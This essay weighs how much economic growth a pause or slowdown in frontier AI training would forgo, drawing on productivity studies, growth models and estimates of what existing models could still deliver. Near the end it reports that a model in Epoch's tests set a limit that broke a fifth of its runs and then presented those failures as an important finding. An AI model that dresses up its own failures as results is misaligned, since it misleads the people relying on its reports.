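Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI has begun to help productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" and distinguishes them from the extra demand created by building data centres. In July he guessed that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), a Chinese news report by 冯 (2026). Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same reporter that he saw no "AI miracle" and that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

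The official figures are too imprecise to settle this disagreement. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its count of hours for 2024 and 2025, its estimate of average growth since 2019 rose from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year. Over six years, that difference adds up to more than 1 per cent of output, at least twice Furman's estimate for AI. The figures are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but they could easily miss an effect worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

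### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later offered an explanation called the productivity J-curve. A general technology brings gains only after firms have retrained people, reorganised work and rewritten procedures. Statisticians count the hours spent on these changes but mostly do not count the results as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

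A firm of 100 people might produce $20 million of goods a year. It takes five of them off their normal jobs to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $19 million, so measured productivity drops by 5 per cent. The redesign is valuable, but the statistics don't count it as an investment. Two years later the same 100 people produce $22 million, 10 per cent more than at the start. The statistics now overstate the technology's contribution, because part of the rise is a return on the uncounted investment.

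Some of the evidence fits this account. Danish employers invested in training and new procedures without any visible effect on earnings, which Humlum and Vestergaard regard as typical of the dip. Furman also describes some firms as being in the dip, because many of their people are working out how to use AI but the firms have not yet seen gains. He thinks most firms have barely started, while perhaps 10 per cent have learned to use AI well and gained a lot. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that a general technology usually gets better and cheaper before firms adopt it, and that national productivity rises only after they do.

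In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the rise in productivity had begun. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms moved into a "harvest phase". Others were unconvinced. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated growth for 2025 at about 1.9 per cent, just below the long-run average of about 2 per cent. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives the official figure as 2.1 per cent, which is respectable but weak evidence that such a phase has begun.

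More seriously, the J-curve is hard to disprove while productivity is flat, because one would expect weak figures whether or not a boom was coming. A fairer test is whether the firms that invested earliest pull ahead first. The company that He and colleagues studied is encouraging, because its developers' gains kept growing for at least nine months after they adopted AI. The Danish workplaces are less encouraging, at least up to the end of 2024.

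If the J-curve is right, most of the gains from reorganising work around existing models have yet to arrive, and a pause in training would not stop them. A pause might even bring some of those gains forward if firms now rebuild their procedures every time a much better model appears. But a better model might need less reorganisation, in which case a pause would keep firms in the J-curve's initial dip for longer.

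### Benefits that GDP misses

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay for things, so it misses most of the value of a free chatbot. Economists call that missing value consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. Someone who values a month of a chatbot at $50 and pays $20 for it gets a surplus of $30, or the full $50 if the chatbot is free.

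Researchers estimate the total by offering people money to give up a service for a month. Of 100 users, perhaps 70 would refuse $20, 40 would refuse $100 and 10 would refuse $300. Plotting the number of refusals at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is what access is worth to the whole group. In more careful studies, researchers actually pay some participants to give up the service, so that people have a reason to answer honestly.

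Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) used this approach to estimate that generative AI gave Americans a surplus of $97 billion in 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026, roughly half a per cent of American output, and found that the median value per user had tripled in a year. Gains of this kind are common with new technology. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites earlier studies that found households benefited greatly from online shopping and good home internet.

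The AI figures are rough. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which pushes the estimates up. Part of what users value may also be time saved at work, which GDP can already include.

The bigger problem for judging a pause is that the researchers ask people about giving up AI altogether, whereas a pause would let them keep the models they already have. It would be better to ask how much people would want to be paid to use last year's model instead of this year's. A user might want $90 a month to give up AI but only $10 a month to go back a year. By the end of a one-year pause, she would be losing about $10 a month in value, assuming the next year's progress would have been worth as much to her as the last year's.

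### Older models and newer ones

Most of these studies tested AI tools that people have since replaced, and few separated the effect of using a newer model from the effect of using AI at all.

| Evidence | AI that people were using | Does it compare older AI with newer? |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | An assistant based on GPT-3, 2020–21 | No |
| Noy and Zhang | ChatGPT in early 2023 | No |
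| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbots of 2023 and 2024 | No |
| METR, two trials | Tools of early 2025, then of late 2025 | Loosely, because the tasks and most of the developers changed |
| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and agents, 2022–26 | Yes, by kind of tool |
| He and colleagues | Tools up to April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | They tried, but could not separate the effects |

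He and colleagues came closest to the question that matters for a pause, which is whether output rose because the models had improved or because developers had learned to use them. They looked for a jump in output after each of three model releases. As a check, they ran the same test on an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The invented release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones. Developers were using AI more every month while the models were improving, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

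Demirer and colleagues have better evidence that newer AI helps, because the effects they measured followed the timing of major model launches. Their results roughly suggest that if an early pause had left developers with nothing better than autocomplete, AI would have raised their releases by about 10 per cent instead of 30. That probably overstates the loss, since engineers could have built better software around the older models. The loss would look much larger if measured in commits, and close to zero if measured by the use of new apps.

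Respondents to METR's survey also thought AI was becoming more useful. They said it had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. These figures are memories and guesses from people who may well misjudge their own speed, and the increase, too, combines the effects of better models and more practice.

None of these studies of workers and firms covers models from the second half of 2026, and the official statistics that cover those months cannot isolate the models' effect. A large firm could measure the benefit lost by not using newer models more directly by keeping a random half of its teams on one model for a year, giving the other half each new release, and comparing what the two groups finished.

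## How much growth do economic models say restraint would lose?

Economic models give enormously different estimates of how much AI will add to growth. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports published forecasts ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra annual growth over a decade. In an economy that would grow at 2 per cent a year without AI, a pause that eliminated AI's whole contribution for two years would leave output 0.2 per cent lower than without the pause under the lowest forecast, and about 40 per cent lower under the highest.

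### From task savings to the whole economy

Many of the cautious forecasts rest on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When an activity becomes cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly the percentage fall in cost multiplied by the activity's share of spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 5 per cent of a country's spending and software makes it 20 per cent cheaper, the country can produce about 1 per cent more with the same resources (0.05 × 0.2). This is why forecasters multiply the share of work that AI affects by the rate of adoption and the saving per task.

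Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied it to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years. To estimate the saving on those tasks, he averaged the results of two early experiments, one by Noy and Zhang on writing tasks and one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support agents. The average saving was 27 per cent of labour costs, or about 14.4 per cent of all costs, including equipment and other capital.

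**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066**

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 per cent over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Other economists have used different evidence and reached much higher figures. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.7 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's.

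If Acemoglu is right, even giving up AI altogether for ten years would reduce growth only slightly. But the savings in his estimate come from AI models of 2020 to 2023, so it mostly measures the gains from using those early models more widely. That wider use could continue during a pause, and we can learn little from his estimate about what better models would add.

Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for small changes. As a task gets cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their money on it, so each further saving is worth less. The theorem leaves out faster research, where many people expect AI's largest benefits.

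### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model that can handle large changes. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company. In the model, all production consists of tasks, such as reviewing contracts. AI can help a worker with a task or do it alone, in which case capital (mainly computers) replaces labour. AI affects only management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 per cent of American workers. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and workers who lose their jobs may take a long time to find new ones.

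The paper gives three scenarios for the start of 2030, without saying how likely any of them is:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
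| GDP, compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's view. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they fed the answers into the model, the median result was a gain of 8.6 per cent, very close to the gain in the substantial scenario.

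Hulten's theorem gives a good approximation for the substantial scenario. Labour accounts for 60 per cent of costs, and a productivity gain of 57 per cent is 0.45 in the model's logarithmic units, so total factor productivity rises by about 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 per cent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 per cent, because AI makes investment more profitable, which raises the capital stock by 14 per cent. Some of the extra GDP has to pay for that capital, so the loss of GDP under restraint would overstate the loss of consumption.

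The gains also go mostly to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher than without AI, but total labour income is only 0.5 per cent higher. Wages are 11.5 per cent lower in the exposed occupations and 34 per cent higher in other jobs.

Faster research adds very little by 2030. In the model, research receives a set share of GDP, so AI increases research by making the economy richer. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up about a third higher. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even a permanent increase of that size would raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 per cent, and that would take decades. By 2030 the stock is 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

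Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. In their model, new ideas do not help automate more work, and any benefit from AI improving itself is already part of the assumed savings. The paper therefore can't show how much growth a pause would lose if AI were about to automate AI research, as many advocates of restraint expect.

### From the scenarios to a pause

None of these figures measures the cost of a pause. Korinek and colleagues compare each scenario with an economy that has no AI, but people would keep their existing models during a pause. Subtracting one scenario's figure from another's wouldn't measure the cost either, because the scenarios also differ in how fast people adopt AI and how often it replaces workers, which a limit on training would not directly change.

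The paper's version of Hulten's formula can give a rough idea of how much growth a pause would lose, though the paper does not model one. Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks that AI affected in mid-2026 at 14 per cent. Suppose training had stopped then, while adoption kept rising as fast as in each scenario. The saving per task would then stay at its 2026 level. The share of tasks affected would stay at 14 per cent, or rise to 20 per cent if people found new uses for old models.

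| Scenario | Productivity gain by 2030 without a pause | Gain with models frozen in mid-2026 | Forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.7% | 0.5–0.7% | 0–0.2 points |
| Substantial | 3.2% | 1.2–1.7% | 1.6–2.1 points |
| Extreme | 14.4% | 2.3–3.2% | 11.2–12.1 points |

Existing AI models would deliver most of the gain in the modest scenario, between a third and a half of it in the substantial one, and less than a quarter in the extreme one. For the substantial scenario, the paper's approximate equation for output implies that a pause of three and a half years would lower GDP by roughly 3 to 5 per cent by 2030. The loss would be larger if firms adopted AI more slowly because it had stopped improving.

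If everything about AI, including adoption, happened a year later, the economy in each scenario would miss its latest year of extra growth. GDP at the start of 2030 would be about 0.4 per cent lower in the modest scenario, 3.3 per cent lower in the substantial one and 12.5 per cent lower in the extreme one. Pacing that delayed only the models, but not their adoption, should cost less.

### Tool World and Agent World

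*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND Corporation report, compares two possible economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems can do any work at least as well as a person and can copy themselves. The choice between these futures resembles the one behind Aguirre's rule for "tool" AI.

In Agent World, AI agents count as workers:

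**output = K^0.35 × [A × (people + ω × agents)]^0.65**

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, and ω is the number of human workers that one agent is worth, from 1 to 10. In Tool World the number of agents is zero. Technology improves in both worlds as researchers find new ideas, though each discovery makes the next one harder. Tools make human researchers 10 to 90 per cent more productive, while each agent does the research of 1 to 20 people. The number of agents also grows as the economy buys more computers, and the extra output pays for still more computers.

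Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, a mean difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was 2.6 points, and Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of the simulations.

The report is inconsistent about how much larger Agent World's economy would be in 2045, giving the ratio as three, 3.6 and "nearly four". These are averages, and a few simulations with explosive growth pull them up. An economy that grew for 20 years at Agent World's median rate of 4.6 per cent would be only about 1.65 times as large as one that grew at 2.0 per cent.

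The results also depend heavily on guesses. The difference in growth depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support, and Sytsma's highest value for this is 1,000 times the lowest. The share of GDP that goes into computing, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 per cent, was also important.

Sytsma calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP to make up for its slower growth up to 2045. The lower figure is for people who are most averse to risk, because they care most about the worst outcomes, and in the worst simulations Agent World's economy does little better than Tool World's. No simulation includes a catastrophe, because Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, Tool World's other advantages would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times annual GDP.

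The design of Tool World also makes it look worse. Its growth depends by definition on the number of people, and Sytsma acknowledges that this makes Agent World's lead unsurprising. Tools in Tool World help the economy only by speeding up research, so a lawyer who saves an hour a day with a chatbot adds nothing directly to output. This leaves out the kind of gain experiments have measured most often. A pause today also wouldn't create Tool World, because existing agents already carry out long tasks on their own.

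Sytsma's estimate of the value of speed is closer to what pacing would forgo. If agents could start copying themselves one year earlier, the gain would be worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP, or 5 per cent for each month. But this estimate counts all growth in output as a benefit of the earlier date, including growth that would have happened anyway. At the report's main discount rate of 8 per cent, ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would account for about a third of the estimate.

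### Weak links and explosive growth

In the RAND model, an AI agent can replace a person at any task. Economists disagree most about what happens if AI can do many tasks but not all of them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also worked on the Anthropic Institute paper, argues that the remaining tasks, which he calls "weak links", will hold growth back. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer did in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

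Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, and Jones calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Jones's essay also appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. According to Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor, GDP rises by just 19 per cent in one of the essay's examples, where AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

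These results depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and people do the same amount of everything else as before. With an elasticity of σ, output grows by this multiple:

**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))**

| Elasticity | 2% of tasks unlimited | 50% of tasks unlimited | 90% of tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
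| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.61 | 1.03 times | 2.9 times | 35 times |

Jones's figure for software fits an elasticity of 0.5, while the 19 per cent for cognitive labour fits 0.2. At 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues also use, automating half of all tasks would double output. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software development is much closer to 0.2, though software may not be typical of the whole economy. All the multiples would be higher if people moved from the automated tasks to the remaining ones.

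Jones and Tonetti offer historical evidence that a long freeze could lose a great deal of growth, even though weak links may seem to limit the loss. They estimate that total factor productivity in American business would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023 if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. Most growth comes from giving machines new tasks, because weak links soon limit the gains from improving machines at the tasks they already do.

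This is good evidence against a permanent limit on the kinds of work AI may do, but much weaker evidence against a pause of a year or two, because the imagined freeze lasts 73 years and covers every kind of automation. Jones and Tonetti also had to use ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call their results preliminary.

If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, Jones and Tonetti expect growth to reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a forecast from their paper that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040. A two-year pause could forgo only a fraction of that gain by then. But if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026)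 puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger instead expects at least 30 per cent by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

The model in *GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, also produces much faster growth. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes into more computing power. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in this model can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks.

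GATE also includes weak links, with a default setting that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, a little higher than the 0.5 in the Anthropic Institute paper. But Potlogea and Ho found that even much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent very fast growth. They also tried adding investor uncertainty, weaker incentives to invest in research, and workers who could not move to new tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 per cent a year once AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

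The larger difference is how quickly automation arrives. Jones and Tonetti base its speed on decades of American data, whereas in GATE an economy can automate quickly by spending enough on computing. GATE also leaves out the slow spread of technology through firms and the difficulty of building robots for physical work. It calculates that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and its default settings predict growth of 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho themselves call that forecast far too aggressive, and the productivity figures for 2026 show no sign that such a boom is about to begin.

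In GATE, a compute cap would lose an extremely large amount of growth because it would break the loop between investment and automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a short limit would lose little at first. The best evidence about which model is closer to the truth would be whether spending on computing soon automates tasks that have so far been hard to automate, such as those that need judgement or physical work.

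Jones thinks AI could eventually speed up growth a great deal, but that weak links may delay the benefits and bring the harms sooner. AI would have to automate nearly every link to transform the economy, but someone could do enormous damage by using it to break just one, such as the financial system. If so, restraint in the early years would give up less growth than AI's eventual benefits might suggest, while the danger could already be serious.

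### When slower is better

Growth can also be too fast for the people it affects. In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi study workers who lose their jobs to machines, take a long time to find new ones and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A firm that automates a job compares the cost today with the savings over many years. It has no reason to consider that displaced workers need money now and would give up a lot of future income to get it. Beraja and Zorzi find that firms therefore automate too quickly, and that a government should slow them down even if it has no interest in reducing inequality.

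Their argument supports slower adoption more than a pause in training. It also assumes that the government cannot support displaced workers well enough in other ways, so generous unemployment insurance would weaken it. But the problem could be large if AI improves fast. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment among workers from the exposed occupations reaches 17.9 per cent. They also describe a case in which GDP rises by 7.2 per cent but fully compensating those workers would take 84 per cent of the gain. Slowing down would then forgo a lot of output but might do much less harm to most people's living standards. Sytsma also cites Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's argument that gradual adoption gives people time to learn about a technology's dangers.

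Climate damage would also offset some of the gains, though probably only a small part. Sytsma cites a forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030. If they ran at full power all year on electricity that produced 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 1.1 billion tonnes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne does about $190 of damage, so the total would be roughly $220 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of world output. If the whole world gained as much from AI as the American economy does in the modest scenario, the damage would cancel about an eighth of the gain, compared with about a fortieth in the substantial scenario. A pause would avoid only some of this damage, because existing models would keep using electricity.

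## How much could existing models still deliver during a pause?

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks how much growth the economy would lose during a pause over one year, five years and longer periods, and defines the pause precisely enough for someone to try to estimate the loss. In this scenario, the best models of September 2026 become freely available and nobody trains anything better. People may still refine those models a little, improve the software around them, run them more efficiently, and reorganise companies to make better use of them.

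Guthmann doesn't estimate how much existing models could still deliver during a pause, which depends partly on the pause's rules. Guthmann tentatively proposes letting each team refine a model every year with about 1% of the computation used to train it. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the limit on further training in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

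There is some evidence about what existing models could add if many more people used them, but nobody can observe what would have come from the models that a pause prevented.

### Anthropic's estimate

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, calculated for Anthropic how much the models of 2025 would raise American productivity if the whole economy adopted them within ten years. They used 100,000 anonymised conversations from the Claude app:

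1. Claude read each conversation and estimated how long a professional would have needed for the task without AI, and how long it took with AI. The tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average, and AI saved about 80 per cent of that time.
2. The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET, a standard American list of the tasks in each occupation, and took the median estimate for each task.
3. Claude estimated how much of their working time people in each occupation spend on each task.
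4. The researchers weighted each task by that share of time and by the occupation's share of all wages, then added up the gains with Hulten's theorem. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations counted as no gain.

Tamkin and McCrory calculated that current models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years, enough to double the average rate since 2019. They assumed that neither the models nor people's skill in using them would improve, so their calculation comes close to Guthmann's freeze.

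A gain of 1.8 points a year adds up to about 18 per cent over ten years. AI would produce the same gain if it made about 11 per cent of paid work five times faster, since a fivefold speed-up is a gain of 1.61 in the calculation's logarithmic units (0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.18). Software developers account for 19 per cent of the total gain, while restaurants, construction and retail contribute little.

Apart from official figures on wages and employment, nearly all the numbers came from Claude. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their hours. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as accurately as the developers had in advance (a correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50, where 1 is perfect), although it saw only a title and a short description of each task. But the test covered only software and did not check how much time AI saves.

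The 80 per cent figure is probably too high. It leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after a conversation ends, which Claude can't observe. For example, Claude estimated that some users had finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes, but a careful teacher would need longer just to review the plan. People also tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, while the calculation applies the saving to every instance of a task. Tamkin and McCrory note that controlled experiments have mostly found savings of 14 to 56 per cent, and sometimes a loss of time, though many of those experiments tested older models.

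### Failures and bottlenecks

Anthropic soon cut its estimate. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) used a million conversations from the app and a million records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The initial result was again 1.8 points, which the report then adjusted for two problems.

Claude often fails, so Appel and colleagues had it judge whether it had succeeded at each task, then multiplied the time saved by the success rate. On the API, Claude succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent of those that would take more than five hours.

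The other problem was that AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job. Suppose a teacher spends a fifth of her time planning lessons, and AI makes her five times faster at it. If planning could easily substitute for her other work, with an elasticity of 1, her output would rise 38 per cent under the formula. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise only 19 per cent, because better plans are a poor substitute for time with her pupils.

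| Assumptions | Extra productivity growth a year | Total over ten years, without compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds, elasticity of 1 | 1.8 points | 18% |
| Allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 points | 10–12% |
| Allowing for failures, elasticity of 0.5 | 0.6–0.8 points | 6–8% |

If workers could instead shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain would be 2.2 to 2.6 points a year before accounting for failures.

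Even after adjusting for failures, the estimate is slightly too high, because it counts a failed attempt as saving no time when it wastes some. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, but the AI fails one time in three. Multiplying the 80 per cent saving by the success rate gives 53 per cent. But a worker who has to redo the task without AI after each failure spends 32 minutes on average, a saving of 47 per cent.

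The estimate could also be too low for a pause that began now. According to Anthropic, the conversations in the second study mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. A pause in late 2026 would preserve much more capable models, which should fail less often at the same tasks. The estimate also leaves out scientific discoveries and the gains from reorganising firms, both of which people could continue to pursue during a pause.

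Taken at face value, these figures suggest that existing models would still raise the country's productivity by about 1.2 to 3.6 per cent over a two-year pause, and by 3 to 9 per cent over five years. To estimate what the country would lose, we also need to know how fast people would adopt AI and how much better the models not built during the pause would have been.

### How long adoption takes

Earlier technologies took decades to spread. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States until about 1920, nearly four decades after Edison's power station opened in 1882. Its largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to arrive. People bought only 20 million personal computers in 1990, 19 years after the microprocessor came out.

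If AI spread this slowly, a two-year pause would end while most firms were still learning to use the models of 2026. But electric motors and generators kept improving throughout those four decades, and computers improved enormously. The history is good evidence that adoption takes time, but it doesn't show how much people would have gained from the motors of 1882 alone.

AI seems to be spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Appel and colleagues found that American states with low use of Claude were catching up quickly. At that pace, use per person would be equal across the country in two to five years, compared with about half a century for important technologies of the twentieth century. This forecast extrapolates from only three months of data, and even if use became equal, every state could still be far from using AI for most of the work it can do.

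Use also remains narrow. The ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of conversations in the Claude app. In about half of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks, but a task may appear in the data only because a few enthusiasts tried it. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, which also suggests that existing models could still deliver much more.

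Fast adoption would bring more of the remaining gain into a two-year pause, but leave less for the later years of a longer one.

### A worked example

Suppose that full use of existing models would add 8 per cent to a country's output, the top of the range in Anthropic's most cautious estimate. This figure combines two of the earlier factors, the share of work affected and the saving per task. People now use AI for 30 per cent of the work where it would help, so AI has raised output by 2.4 per cent.

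Over the next two years, adoption rises to 60 per cent. If the models are frozen, the gain doubles to 4.8 per cent. Without a pause, new models raise the potential from 8 to 12 per cent, and the gain reaches 7.2 per cent. The country therefore loses 2.4 per cent of output to the pause, half of the 4.8-point increase it would otherwise have had.

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

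| Changed assumption | Gain with models frozen | Gain without a pause | Forgone | Share of the increase lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 7.2% | 2.4 points | 50% |
| Adoption reaches only 40% on both paths | 3.2% | 4.8% | 1.6 points | 67% |
| New models raise the potential only to 9% | 4.8% | 5.4% | 0.6 points | 20% |
| Better software raises the frozen models' potential to 10% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.2 points | 25% |
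| Half of users have not yet switched to the new models | 4.8% | 6.0% | 1.2 points | 33% |
| The pause itself holds adoption to 45% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 3.6 points | 75% |

Slow adoption reduces the output lost to a pause but increases the share of the gains lost, because existing models contribute less growth. Advocates of restraint could therefore correctly cite the smaller loss in output, and opponents could correctly cite the larger share of gains lost.

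The loss also rises with the length of the pause. Suppose the potential would grow by 2 points a year without a pause, while adoption rises to 45 per cent after one year, 60 after two, 75 after five and 90 after ten.

| Length of the freeze | Gain with models frozen | Gain without a freeze | Forgone | Average growth lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6% | 4.5% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
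| 2 years | 4.8% | 7.2% | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 years | 6.0% | 13.5% | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 years | 7.2% | 25.2% | 18.0 points | 1.8 points |

A ten-year freeze loses twice as much growth a year as a one-year freeze, because the loss affects more users and the models that were never built would have kept getting better. The last two rows depend heavily on AI continuing to improve at the same pace. If new models stopped adding to the potential once it reached 12 per cent, the ten-year freeze would lose only 3.6 points.

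### Would people adopt frozen models as quickly?

A pause could slow adoption, as in the table's last variation, and this is a serious objection to treating existing models as a cushion. Some firms that now find AI too unreliable might never adopt it without better models.

New models matter more to some people than to others, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Anthropic's strongest public model is not noticeably better than its cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends the stronger model for difficult, complex or long tasks. People who mainly want help with letters and spreadsheets would have little reason to wait for the next model.

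Users may also get more out of the same model as they practise. The Decoder reports that a later Anthropic study raised the possibility that using AI well is a skill that builds over time. If so, a frozen model would become more useful during a pause, a gain that Anthropic's productivity estimate doesn't include.

### Where cheaper AI comes from

Price is another obstacle to wider use. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that the price of Fable 5.2 already isn't justified for many tasks. For those tasks, a much stronger model at the same price would add nothing, but a cheaper one might add a lot.

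Opponents of restraint can reply that cheaper AI often comes from frontier research. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says produces output up to 30 per cent faster, costs considerably less than Fable 5.1. In a test of everyday computer work, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6 per cent, while its predecessor took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7 per cent. A freeze would stop improvements of this kind.

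Prices could still fall in other ways. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that the speed at which chips run models can improve much more than their raw arithmetic speed suggests. If companies stopped using chips for frontier training, they would also have more chips to serve customers. A pause that covered only more capable models would let developers train small, cheap models to imitate the best existing ones.

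How far prices fell would therefore depend on the form of restraint. Guthmann's freeze allows engineers to make models cheaper to run, and publishing the weights would let many companies compete to offer the same model. The draft treaty would block several of these ways of lowering prices, because it restricts new training and bans research into more efficient AI chips.

### Work that has to be right

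Some uses need more reliability than any present model has. Epoch AI has tested this on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it.

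Newer models also fell short of the employee standard. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met it on any task, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

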